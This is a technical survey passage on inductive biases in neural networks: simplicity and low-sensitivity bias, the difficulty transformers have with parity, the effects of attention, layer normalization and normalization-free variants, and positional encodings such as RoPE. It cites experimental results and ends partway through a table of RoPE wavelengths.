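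A random network gives two inputs different one-bit answers with probability arccos(c)/π, so the final value of c determines how sensitive the network is. With bits written as +1 and −1, two seven-bit strings that differ in one bit start at c = 5/7. Seven times the probability that their answers differ is the expected average sensitivity. The table below applies this to ReLU and to erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh. The weight scale σ_w² is the variance of the weights times the number of inputs to the layer.

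| Random network | 2 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers | 32 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, any weight scale | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Erf, σ_w² = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Erf, σ_w² = 4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

A function chosen at random has an average sensitivity of 3.5, so the deepest erf network with large weights has no preference for insensitive functions. Yang and Salman reached the same conclusion after finding that this network is equally likely to compute any function whose output flips when all the input bits flip. ReLU and erf networks already differ with two hidden layers. In samples of 10,000 random networks, one function made up more than 10% of the ReLU sample, whereas no function appeared twice in the erf sample with σ_w² = 4.

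They also proved that fully connected networks always retain one weak form of the bias. Among parities of an odd number of bits, the kernel's eigenvalue never increases with the number of bits, and the same holds among parities of an even number. Complex parities can still dominate as a group because there are more of them. For example, seven bits have 7 parities of one bit but 35 of three bits.

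Even for ReLU networks, the effect of depth depends on the measure. With many input bits, the same theory gives the share of a random function's variance that comes from parities of each size. Adding a second hidden layer raises the constant part's share from 32% to 49% and lowers that of single bits from 50% to 30%, so the typical function becomes flatter. But the share from parities of three or more bits also rises, from 2% to 7%. This increase may explain why Yang and Salman found that deeper ReLU networks were better at learning products of many bits. They also found a best depth for each number of bits, beyond which more layers made the results worse.

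Mingard and colleagues tested whether the two regimes matter after training. They used ten-layer tanh networks and increased σ_w from 1 to 8, which moves the networks deep into the chaotic regime. Even at σ_w = 8, they estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Complex functions are still more probable as a group because there are so many more of them. This can happen even when the bias is only slightly too weak to offset their number. If the probability of a function of complexity K fell as 2^(−0.9K) while the number of such functions grew as 2^K, functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

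Even after training on seven-bit functions, networks with σ_w = 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, while networks with σ_w = 8 usually learned a more complex one. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, both larger weights and more layers made tanh networks generalize worse. Changing σ_w barely affected the random-weight prior of ReLU networks. Each layer had its own weights in all these experiments, so the results do not show what happens when a network applies the same layers repeatedly.

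### Architecture or optimizer?

Teney and colleagues argue that the simplicity bias comes from the architecture and that gradient descent is not needed to explain it. Their white-noise network is good evidence that gradient descent alone does not produce the bias, since the network was trained in the same way as ordinary networks and did not generalize. They also trained ReLU networks on rapidly varying waves and then on slower ones. Traces of the fast waves remained at first but disappeared with enough further training, so starting from a complex function did not make the final one complex. But gradient descent moved these networks back towards simple functions, so the optimizer may still contribute to the bias. Teney and colleagues say that their results do not invalidate earlier work on the biases of gradient descent, and that most of their models and datasets were small.

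Large changes of architecture do not always change the simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on synthetic data with several features, each sufficient to predict the label. A feature counted as simpler if a classifier needed fewer straight pieces to use it. All three kinds of network relied only on the simplest feature. Scrambling that feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling the others had no effect.

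Mingard and colleagues use the random-weight prior to explain why large networks generalize at all, but not what makes one working network better than another. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds. Alignment arguments usually compare two fairly simple rules, so they depend on the kind of detail that this work leaves open.

Training can also shift the bias away from the random-weight prior in a predictable direction. Yang and Salman compared training all layers of a network with training only the last layer, which leaves the random features in place. In their theory, training all layers generally gives more weight to complex functions. In their experiments, training all layers also worked better for nearly every target, and training only the last layer had a meaningful advantage only when the target was a constant.

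Experiments with Muon isolate the optimizer's effect more directly because they keep the architecture fixed. Dragutinović and colleagues built a network with seven input formats and seven output formats, all connected through one shared layer. The task was the same for every pair of formats, but the network was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairs. With SGD, it learned the common rule and answered correctly on the other 35 pairs. With a simplified Muon, it also fitted the training data perfectly, but it memorized the pairs separately and failed on the new ones. After training, the shared layer had a rank of about 4 with SGD, which matches the four items in the task, and a much higher effective rank with the simplified Muon.

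They found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. It was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the familiar step of 2, but with Muon it did badly on −2. These are small, artificial tasks, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train very large models with plain SGD, so the comparison may not apply to the choices that laboratories face.

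The effect of depth can also depend on the optimizer. Jacobs and Burkholz studied simple linear networks in which each output coefficient is the product of L weights, one per layer. Starting from small weights, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients at any depth. A simplified Muon with batch noise instead minimizes the sum of |θ|^(1+1/L), where θ is a coefficient, so adding layers makes its solutions sparser. For L = 2, this sum is 1 for a single coefficient of 1 and 0.5 for four coefficients of 0.25, which strongly favors spreading the effect over many inputs. For L = 20, the sum for the four coefficients is 0.93, so most of that advantage is gone.

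The evidence from larger models is weaker. Jacobs and Burkholz trained an image transformer on ImageNet with Muon and found that smaller batches gave a lower effective rank. In the matrices that determine its attention scores, the effective rank was about 42% higher with the largest batches than with the smallest. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they increased the learning rate in proportion. The change was consistent across runs, but they did not test whether it affects which rules the model learns.

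## Attention and the preference for insensitive functions

An attention head takes a weighted average of tokens, and an average over many tokens changes little when one of them changes. Suppose a head scores N tokens as s₁, …, s_N. Softmax, the function that converts scores into weights, gives token i the weight

w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If all the attention scores are equal, each of the N tokens gets weight 1/N, so flipping one bit of a 40-bit input changes the average by 1/40. If the scores differ by at most B, no weight exceeds e^B/N, so for a fixed B the influence of a single token still shrinks as the input grows.

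A network can still compute majority despite this dilution, because its later layers only have to tell whether the average is above one half. For parity, the output must be the same for averages of 20/40 and 22/40 but different for 21/40. The later layers would have to compute a function that switches 40 times as the average rises from 0 to 1, and ordinary networks learn such high-frequency functions last.

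An attention head can avoid dilution by scoring one token far above the rest. To keep half its weight on one token out of 1,000, the head must score that token higher than the others by ln 999 ≈ 6.9, and the required margin grows with the logarithm of the input length. Focusing on one token is enough to copy the first bit, but it does not help with parity, because parity depends on every bit and such a head ignores all but one. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, point out that bounds on the influence of a single bit explain why parity is hard but wrongly predict that copying the first bit is hard too.

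### Parity and the number of layers

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for all input lengths. In a one-layer transformer, the answer depends only on what the heads compute at the last position. Once the last bit is fixed, each number in a head's output is a ratio of two sums, and every other bit contributes one separate term to each sum. The rest of the computation then reduces to checking the signs of several polynomials in the input bits, and the number and degree of these polynomials do not grow with the input length n.

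An earlier theorem bounds the average sensitivity of the sign of such a polynomial by √n times a power of log n. The same bound therefore applies to the whole transformer, while the average sensitivity of parity is n. The bound is nearly tight, because one layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is about √(2n/π). For 101 bits, this is about 8, compared with 101 for parity.

Two layers are enough to compute parity, but the known two-layer constructions rely on impractical devices, such as a positional encoding that includes the input length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention that avoids these devices and layer normalization. In outline, it encodes the number of ones, directs attention to the position whose index equals that number, and reads off whether the position is even or odd. The correct position's score must exceed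 all others by a margin that grows as n⁶. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them.

### Transformers and LSTMs on Boolean functions

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes one token at a time and updates a memory. Parity suits an LSTM, which only has to store one bit and flip it at each 1.

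They first measured the sensitivity of random networks, mostly on 20-bit strings. For a random Boolean function, half of all single-bit flips change the output. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, LSTMs were less sensitive than a random function, and transformers were far less sensitive than LSTMs. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was lower.

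The researchers also looked for five-bit parity among 10 million random networks of each kind. About 1 in 30,000 LSTMs computed it, but none of the transformers did. If even 1 in 3 million transformers computed parity, the sample would very probably have included one, so parity seems to be at least 100 times rarer among the transformers than among the LSTMs.

The difference persisted after training. The researchers gave random labels to 1,000 strings of 40 bits and trained both kinds of network to fit every label. Both started with insensitive functions and moved to more sensitive ones, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity. Since the labels were random, neither solution was more correct.

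The next experiments used targets with a correct answer, including parity over all 40 bits and parity over four of them. Each network had 30,000 training examples.

| Target | Average sensitivity | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 40 | Struggled even to fit the training data | Generalized well |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | 4 | Generalized well | Fitted the training data but did little better than chance on new inputs |

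Transformers still learned the four-bit parity perfectly when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. Another test used ten random functions that each depend on five of 50 bits, with 10% of the labels wrong. Transformers generalized perfectly on all ten, while LSTMs struggled to get above 75% accuracy.

Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the transformers' preference for insensitive functions does not directly explain their success. Transformers failed to generalize well when the target was the parity of five bits out of 100, even though that function is very insensitive. On versions of the sparse tasks with inputs of varying length, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well.

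### Images and text

Images and text have no exact equivalent of flipping a bit, so in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to one token at a time, either a patch of an image or the vector for a piece of a word. Their sensitivity score is the share of these changes that alter the model's prediction. They measured it on the training data and, for images, compared models with similar accuracy.

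| Data | Transformers | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.001 and 0.005 | Convolutional networks: 0.083 and 0.367 |
| ImageNet images, pretrained models | 0.019 | Convolutional network: 0.034 |
| Fashion-MNIST images | 0.010 | Convolutional network: 0.045; fully connected networks: 0.051 and 0.056 |
| Sentence pairs (MRPC) | 0.002 | LSTM: 0.15 |
| Question pairs (QQP) | 0.03 | LSTM: 0.09 |

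The noise level differed between datasets, so only scores within a row are comparable. Transformers had the lowest sensitivity in every row, but the gap ranges from less than twofold on ImageNet to 75-fold on MRPC. Bhattamishra and colleagues found no such gap when they trained both kinds of network to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They measured sensitivity both by replacing words and by adding noise to word vectors, so the choice of measure does not obviously explain the disagreement. The preference for insensitive functions is well established for short bit strings, but its size on real data depends heavily on the task.

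Vasudeva and colleagues also tested which of two perfectly predictive cues a one-layer attention model would use. One cue was a special token that appeared only with one label. The other was a vote among common tokens, most of which matched the label.

In the first version, the special token appeared three times and the vote was 3 to 2. Replacing a single token could overturn the vote but could not remove every copy of the special token. The model relied on the special token, and swapping it for the opposite label's token reduced accuracy to zero. In the second version, the special token appeared only once and the vote was 12 to 5, so no single replacement could overturn the vote. The model then relied on the vote, though this required many more tokens. Low sensitivity therefore predicted which rule the model used better than the number of tokens in the rule did.

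### The order in which transformers learn

Patterns in text can involve two tokens, three or many. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers learn the patterns with fewer tokens first. The number of tokens in a pattern is like the number of bits in a parity, which is closely tied to sensitivity for Boolean functions.

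To separate the patterns, the researchers built simplified transformers whose depth limits how many tokens can interact. The attention weights do not depend on the input, and each layer squares its result before passing it on. A model with n layers captures interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens. The researchers trained models with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used each one to rewrite 620 text samples. This produced "clones" of the data limited to interactions among at most 3, 9 and 33 tokens.

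Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories, and tested it on the clones as training progressed. Its error on the 3-token clone hardly changed after 10,000 steps. Its error on the 9-token clone stopped falling at about 30,000 steps, and its error on the 33-token clone was still falling at 100,000. A two-layer model trained to predict the next token showed the same order, and its error on the clones with few interactions leveled off within 500 steps. They caution that the rewriting procedure may have left some unwanted correlations in the clones.

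Analysis of the simplified model suggests why the order arises. If all the weights start at zero, only the last layer can change at first, because the gradient for the layer before it is multiplied by the last layer's weights. A residual connection gives the last layer direct access to the tokens, so it can learn pairwise patterns by itself. More complex patterns also need the earlier layer, which begins to learn later. This explanation depends on depth, residual connections and gradient descent, and does not involve softmax.

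### Does the bias come from attention?

Transformers differ from convolutional networks in many ways besides attention, such as receiving images as patches. But patches alone do not make a model insensitive. ConvMixer, a convolutional network that also uses patches, had a sensitivity of 0.083 on CIFAR-10, about the same as an ordinary convolutional network. Changing the number of layers or heads in the image transformers did not affect their sensitivity.

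Low sensitivity does not depend on softmax either. Vasudeva and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU in a language model, so the attention weights no longer had to add up to 1. Sensitivity fell slightly further, from 0.002 to 0.001 on MRPC and from 0.03 to 0.02 on QQP. They suggest that softmax tends to concentrate attention on a few tokens, which makes the model more sensitive to those tokens.

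Dilution doesn't fully explain the results with random weights either. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that their random transformers behaved much like models with "hard" attention, where each head selects a single token. Such models are known to compute only functions of low average sensitivity. Attention therefore seems to limit sensitivity by diluting each token's influence when it is spread out, and by ignoring most tokens when it is concentrated.

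A third line of evidence comes from analyzing attention as a filter on the sequence of token vectors. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that every softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter, whatever its queries and keys. "Frequency" here means how the vectors vary from token to token, rather than how fast a network's output changes with its input. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 0, and each gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. The values become 0.6 and 0.4 after one round of attention, and 0.52 and 0.48 after two. Each round leaves the mean unchanged and shrinks the difference to a fifth of its previous size.

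*Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) separates the two effects by splitting the attention matrix into a uniform part, in which every weight is 1/n, and a remainder. The uniform part passes on only the mean of the tokens, and the remainder carries the differences between them. Dilution is therefore the extreme case of this filter, where the remainder is zero.

The filter theorem describes attention alone, however. With a residual connection, the first round in the example above gives 1.6 and 0.4, so the difference relative to the mean falls to 60% of its original size instead of 20%. Multilayer perceptrons can also amplify small differences. This may be why Bhattamishra and colleagues found that random transformers became more sensitive with depth, although stacking attention matrices alone smooths the tokens further. Even with 12 layers, those transformers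 were much less sensitive than one-layer LSTMs. Their sensitivity fell as the inputs grew longer, as expected from dilution, while the LSTMs remained highly sensitive.

Gating, where a network multiplies one internal signal by another, has the opposite tendency. Multiplying a wave of frequency 3 by one of frequency 5 produces waves of frequencies 2 and 8, so a product can contain higher frequencies than either factor. *GmNet* (2025) tracks image classifiers' accuracy on coarse and fine detail separately and reports that gating improves learning from fine detail. This agrees with Teney and colleagues' finding that both gating and attention raised complexity in random networks. Attention has both effects because it multiplies queries by keys to get its scores and then averages. The experiments with random transformers suggest that the averaging matters more for sensitivity to single tokens,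 but they did not include gated transformers.

Theory does not yet explain why transformers are less sensitive than other networks. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that very wide transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention have a weak preference for parities of few bits. Yang and Salman proved the same preference for fully connected networks, so it cannot explain why transformers are less sensitive than those networks. Kövér and colleagues argue that functions with no weight-space volume before training cannot gain any from Bayesian updating on data. Their own transformers learned to copy the first bit at practical input lengths, although their argument implies that long inputs should make this function effectively unlearnable.

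Training can also lower sensitivity without changing the architecture. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and observed grokking. The model did well on unseen examples only from about epoch 9,800, but its sensitivity had been falling steadily since epoch 3,000. The architecture allowed both a sensitive solution and a less sensitive one, and further training moved the model to the less sensitive one.

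### When insensitivity helps and when it hurts

Low sensitivity helps when small changes to the input should not affect the answer. Vasudeva and colleagues found that transformers beat convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise or weather effects, for almost every type of corruption. They then trained a transformer with an extra penalty for changing its output when one patch became noisy. This lowered its sensitivity and made it more robust, mainly to noise and blur. Since the architecture was the same, low sensitivity itself probably contributes to the robustness.

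In arithmetic, changing one digit usually changes the answer, so a preference for insensitive functions can lead a model to learn the wrong rule, especially if the training inputs contain errors. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trapped by Simplicity*. They calculated labels from clean bit strings, then flipped each input bit with probability p. They trained networks on the corrupted strings and tested whether the networks had learned the original function.

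Transformers did well on majority over an odd number of relevant bits. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. They also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs, which almost never succeeded once there was noise. But these are unusual functions, because the original rule is also the best way to predict the label from a corrupted string. For most functions, the best predictor is a different and simpler one. For random functions of many bits, Peters and colleagues derived its expected average sensitivity:

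(n/π) · arccos[2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)]

At p = 0.2 this is about 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the original function. In 3,200 experiments with random functions of a few bits, transformers usually came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed to learn the original function. A network that minimizes its error on noisy data should learn the simpler function even without a simplicity bias, so the bias is not needed to explain most of these failures.

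To isolate the bias, the researchers searched for a target function that predicts noisy data almost as well as the best predictor does. They chose one that returns 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones, and set p = 0.2. The best predictor for the noisy data also returns 1 when two bits are ones. It is only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate on noisy data than the target, but its average sensitivity is 2.6 rather than 3.5. Transformers moved towards this simpler function. LSTMs also failed to learn the target, but because they memorized the training data.

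Adding a reward for sensitivity to the training objective allowed transformers to learn the original function. This is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity had prevented them from learning it, although the reward worked only within a narrow range of strengths. The networks were small and trained on very noisy artificial data, so the result does not show that large language models cannot learn exact arithmetic from imperfect text.

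The same reward did not help with majority over four bits out of 30 at p = 0.32. In that task, the best predictor gives the same answer for almost every input and is much more accurate on noisy data than the true rule. Training would still favor this predictor in a network with no simplicity bias, so changing the architecture would not be enough to recover the true rule.

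## Layer normalization

Attention often dilutes the influence of a single token, and layer normalization can restore it. The operation takes the vector y at one position, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation σ(y):

LN(y) = (y − mean(y)) / √(σ²(y) + ε)

Most versions then multiply each entry by a learned number and add a second learned number. The small constant ε (10⁻⁵ is a common choice) prevents division by zero when all the entries are equal. The table shows the formula's output for a few two-entry vectors.

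| Vector before normalization | After, with ε = 0 | After, with ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.001, −0.001) | (1, −1) | (0.30, −0.30) |
| (−0.001, 0.001) | (−1, 1) | (−0.30, 0.30) |
| (0.0001, −0.0001) | (1, −1) | (0.03, −0.03) |
| (1.001, −1.001) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (0.999, −0.999) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Suppose that flipping one bit of a long input changes the vector from (0.001, −0.001) to (−0.001, 0.001). With ε = 0, normalization makes this difference a thousand times larger. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the factor is about 300, and it can never exceed 1/√ε ≈ 316, so a vector with much smaller entries stays small. If two vectors differ only by a positive scale factor, normalization with ε = 0 erases the difference.

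### Why sensitive transformers are fragile

Hahn and Rofin proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that a transformer needs either this magnification or large weights to compute a highly sensitive function on long inputs. They took the largest value of 1 + 1/√(σ² + ε) in each layer and multiplied these values together to get the total magnification B. For a function of n bits with average sensitivity S,

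C · average(B²) ≥ S / √(n log n) − H/n

where H is the number of attention heads and C grows with the size of the weights. The last term is negligible for long inputs. For parity, S = n, so the right-hand side rises from about 4.7 at 100 bits to 33 at 10,000 bits. For majority it falls from about 0.37 to 0.26. The attention scores in the first layer do not count towards C, so a head there can focus on a single token at no cost. This is why the inequality is consistent with transformers copying the first bit easily.

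Layer normalization magnifies strongly only when a vector's entries are almost equal, and a small change in the weights can remove this effect. Suppose the preceding layer's bias shifts by (0.01, −0.01). The vectors (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) become (0.011, −0.011) and (0.009, −0.009). With ε = 0, both normalize to (1, −1), so the network can no longer distinguish the two inputs.

The main theorem generalizes this example. If a transformer's average sensitivity S grows in proportion to the input length n, moving its weights even a tiny distance in a random direction will change its outputs substantially on average once the inputs are long enough. If the outputs are +1 and −1, the mean squared change is at least S/n, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity, this lower bound is about 1, which is the error of a network that always returns 0. Weights that compute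 parity therefore sit in a sharp minimum, where the error is low but rises steeply nearby. For majority and copying, S/n tends to zero, so the theorem does not imply a sharp minimum. The theorem assumes that the vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as the network has layers. Llama 7B easily meets this condition, with 4,096 entries and 32 layers.

To test the prediction, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. They then added slight noise to the weights of the networks that had succeeded. Each extra bit of input length raised the mean squared change in the output by about 0.05 for parity, 0.002 for majority and less than 0.0001 for copying. By about 30 bits, the change for parity had reached the predicted value of 1. During training on 25-bit parity, the error dropped suddenly as sharpness jumped.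 Weight decay then gradually shrank the weights, while the magnification grew to compensate.

They also trained transformers on part of the input-output table of random ten-bit functions. The transformers filled in the rest of each table, and the resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on these completed tables ended in flatter minima than new ones trained on the original functions.

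The difficulty disappears if the model writes down the running parity after each bit. Each step then depends only on the previous result and the next bit, and sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits.

These results describe the error landscape rather than the path training takes through it, so they explain what transformers learn only to the extent that gradient descent favors flat minima. Hahn and Rofin cite evidence that it does, but note that the link between sharpness and generalization on real data is not straightforward.

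### Functions that occupy no volume

In their study of weight-space volume, Kövér and colleagues treated positive ε separately from ε = 0. They also required a fixed margin, with an output of at least ξ for a yes and at most −ξ for a no.

With ε above zero, the magnification over L layers is at most (1 + 1/√ε)^L at any input length, so flipping one of N bits changes the output by at most a constant divided by N. A flip that changes the answer must move the output by at least 2ξ, which is impossible for large enough N. No transformer with fixed weights can therefore recognize a non-constant function with a fixed margin at all lengths. This rules out even majority, because a single vote can decide a near tie. The transformer might still answer correctly, but its margin would shrink as inputs grow. This limit does not apply to the four-layer parity construction of Kozachinskiy and colleagues,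 because its attention scores grow with the input length.

For 12 layers and ε = 10⁻⁵, the constant that caps the magnification in this argument is about 10³⁰, so the theorem implies little about inputs of realistic length.

With ε = 0 there is no cap, and suitable weights can compute parity. But strong magnification occurs only in parts of the weight space that shrink as the inputs get longer. Kövér and colleagues proved that if the weights are random within fixed bounds, then with probability 1 the transformer has at least

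N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of zero sensitivity at every sufficiently large length N. D is the number of entries in each vector. Functions with fewer such inputs occupy zero volume in the weight space.

This excludes "copy the first bit" for long enough inputs, even though few programs are shorter than one that returns the first bit. So a function can have a short description without being simple for a transformer, in the sense of occupying a large share of its weight space.

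The result reflects a bias of the architecture, not just that many functions have zero-sensitivity inputs. A random Boolean function has at least one such input with a probability of only about 63%. In experiments with 100-bit strings and four ways of drawing random weights, the vast majority of inputs had zero or near-zero sensitivity.

Kövér and colleagues' transformers could still learn to copy the first bit of 100-bit strings because the theorem applies only beyond some unspecified length. For a two-layer transformer with D = 128, the theorem's exponent is 26.75. There are only 2^N inputs of length N, so the guarantee cannot hold until N exceeds about 200. The proof also assumes that the weights stay within fixed bounds, whereas a trained network can use larger attention scores to focus on one token in a longer input.

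Both papers keep the network's size fixed while the input length grows without limit, whereas developers usually increase both. Both papers also study encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Most large language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether decoders face different limits. The theorems are better evidence about which functions are fragile or rare than about what a particular language model will fail to learn.

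### Normalization can speed up high frequencies

In networks that map a position to a color, normalization weakens the usual preference for low frequencies. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks*, analyzed its effect on the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Without normalization, a few eigenvalues are very large and most, including those of high-frequency patterns, are close to zero. They proved that layer normalization greatly reduces the largest eigenvalue and the variance of the eigenvalues but hardly changes their mean, so most of the other eigenvalues must rise.

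Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 9.1 and nine of 0.1, so the mean is 1. If normalization lowers the largest to 5.5 and the mean stays the same, the other nine can rise to 0.5. The network then learns the patterns associated with those nine eigenvalues five times as fast at the same learning rate.

For a one-dimensional signal, Cai and colleagues found that layer normalization moved the peak of the eigenvalue distribution from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit across the training examples, moved it to about 1. Normalized networks also reproduced more fine detail in images. In the image compression tests, however, they started with a learning rate 50 times higher than the unnormalized networks, so the change in eigenvalues at a given learning rate does not explain all of the gain in quality. The proof covers normalization of the last layer only, while the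 experiments applied it before every ReLU.

This is consistent with the work on transformers. Cai and colleagues measured how quickly a network learns a fixed set of points, while Hahn and Rofin studied how stable a solution is when inputs become very long. In both settings, normalization gives small differences between inputs a larger effect. This helps a coordinate network give neighboring pixels different colors, and it lets a transformer compute sensitive functions, though only with finely balanced weights.

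### The effect depends on where normalization is applied

Normalization can also make a network less sensitive, because it removes differences in scale. In the random networks of Teney and colleagues, for instance, it stopped larger weights from making functions more complex. Normalization can help or hurt generalization, depending on whether the network was using scale for something useful.

*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) tested this by normalizing different parts of a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113.

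| What they normalized | How soon the model generalized, compared with no normalization |
|---|---|
| Input to the multilayer perceptron | Much sooner; the fastest version |
| Input to the values only | Much sooner |
| Input to queries, keys and values | Slightly sooner |
| Input to queries and keys only | Later; not within 10,000 epochs |

The multilayer perceptron seems to use the scale of its input as a shortcut for memorizing the training examples. Removing the scale from an unnormalized network during the memorization phase sharply raised its training error, but this effect shrank as the network began to generalize. Queries and keys, by contrast, need scale to control how sharply attention focuses. Without it, attention concentrated on too few tokens for a task that requires combining two numbers.

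All the main versions that Singh and colleagues compared eventually learned similar solutions based on sines and cosines. In this task, the position of the normalization mainly affected how long the network took to learn the general rule.

### Transformers without normalization

In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that layer normalization often maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve. They replaced it with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which applies tanh(αx) to each entry separately and learns α during training. Transformers with DyT matched or outperformed normalized ones on image and language tasks.

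In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better curve and chose erf(αx + s), which they call Derf. It raised the accuracy of an image classifier on ImageNet from 82.3% to 82.8% and matched layer normalization in a GPT-2 language model. In all ten models where they compared training loss, both DyT and Derf had slightly higher loss than normalization. Since Derf did at least as well on new data, they suggest that fixed curves limit overfitting because they cannot adapt to the statistics of each input.

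This effect depends on the amount of data. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained a model with 64 million weights on different amounts of text. With 1 million tokens, DyT lowered the validation loss by 27.3%. The normalized model had memorized its training text, with a training loss of 0.12, compared with 2.47 for DyT. With 118 million tokens, DyT raised the validation loss by 18.8%. About 49% of DyT's inputs fell on the flat parts of the curve with 1 million tokens, but only 23% with 118 million. Verma concludes that flattening large values limits what the model can store, which helps when data are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful. All the runs used far less data per weight than is usual for large language models.

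These studies compare losses and accuracy. They do not measure the sensitivity or frequency of the learned functions, or test which of two rules a model learns from ambiguous training data. Existing theory gives conflicting predictions. DyT magnifies small differences by at most α, apart from a learned rescaling, and α is the same for every input. Kövér and colleagues' argument for a positive ε should therefore carry over. The cap on magnification would be much lower if α stays near 1, which suggests a stronger preference for insensitive functions. But DyT also adds S-shaped curves throughout the network and removes the operation that cancels the effect of large weights. Together, these two changes made Teney and colleagues' random networks more complex. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger in a trained transformer.

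## Positional encodings in transformers

Attention by itself ignores word order, because a token's query and key do not depend on its position unless something adds that information. An encoder without a positional encoding therefore treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words. A decoder without one still gets some information about order, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Engineers can add more positional information in several ways, and their choice affects which rules a transformer learns easily.

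### The main schemes

The original transformer represents a token's position as a vector of sines and cosines at fixed frequencies and adds it to the token's embedding. GPT-3 instead uses learned vectors, one for each position up to a maximum length. Training adjusts these vectors along with the other weights, so a position that never occurs in training keeps its random initial vector.

ALiBi, which the language model BLOOM uses, doesn't change the token vectors. It subtracts r·|i − j| from the attention score between positions i and j, where r is a fixed positive number. If r is 0.1, the score for a token 50 places back drops by 5, and softmax makes its weight about 148 times smaller (e⁵ ≈ 148). T5 also adjusts the score by a number that depends on distance, but learns that number from data. As *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) explains, T5 sorts distances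 into buckets on a logarithmic scale and learns one number for each bucket. All distances beyond a threshold share a number, so the scheme also covers distances that never occurred in training.

A decoder can also work without any positional encoding (NoPE). *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proved that the first layer of such a decoder can recover each token's absolute position. For example, if a head attends equally to all tokens so far, and the start marker has the value 1 and every other token 0, the average is 1/20 at position 20 and 1/21 at position 21.

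### Rotary encoding

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) has become the standard choice in modern language models. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let q and k be one such pair from a query at position i and a key at position j, θ the angle per token, and R(φ) a rotation by φ. The pair contributes

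(R(iθ)q) · (R(jθ)k) = q · R((j − i)θ)k

to the attention score, because rotating both vectors back by iθ leaves their dot product unchanged. With r = i − j, this multiplies out to

a·cos(θr) + b·sin(θr), where a = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and b = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁

For given q and k, the attention score depends only on the distance r between their positions. If θ is 30°, RoPE rotates the vectors at positions 5 and 3 by 150° and 90°, and those at positions 105 and 103 by 3,150° and 3,090°, so the difference is 60° in both cases.

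Each pair rotates at its own speed. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, give the usual formula as θ_m = base^(−2m/d), where d is the size of the head and m runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. A head of size 128 has 64 pairs, and with a base of 10,000 their wavelengths range from about 6 to about 54,000 tokens:

| Pair m | Angle per token, in radians | Tokens per full turn (2π/θ) |
|---|---|---|
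| 0 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 |
| 48 | 0.001 | 6,283 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | 54,400 |

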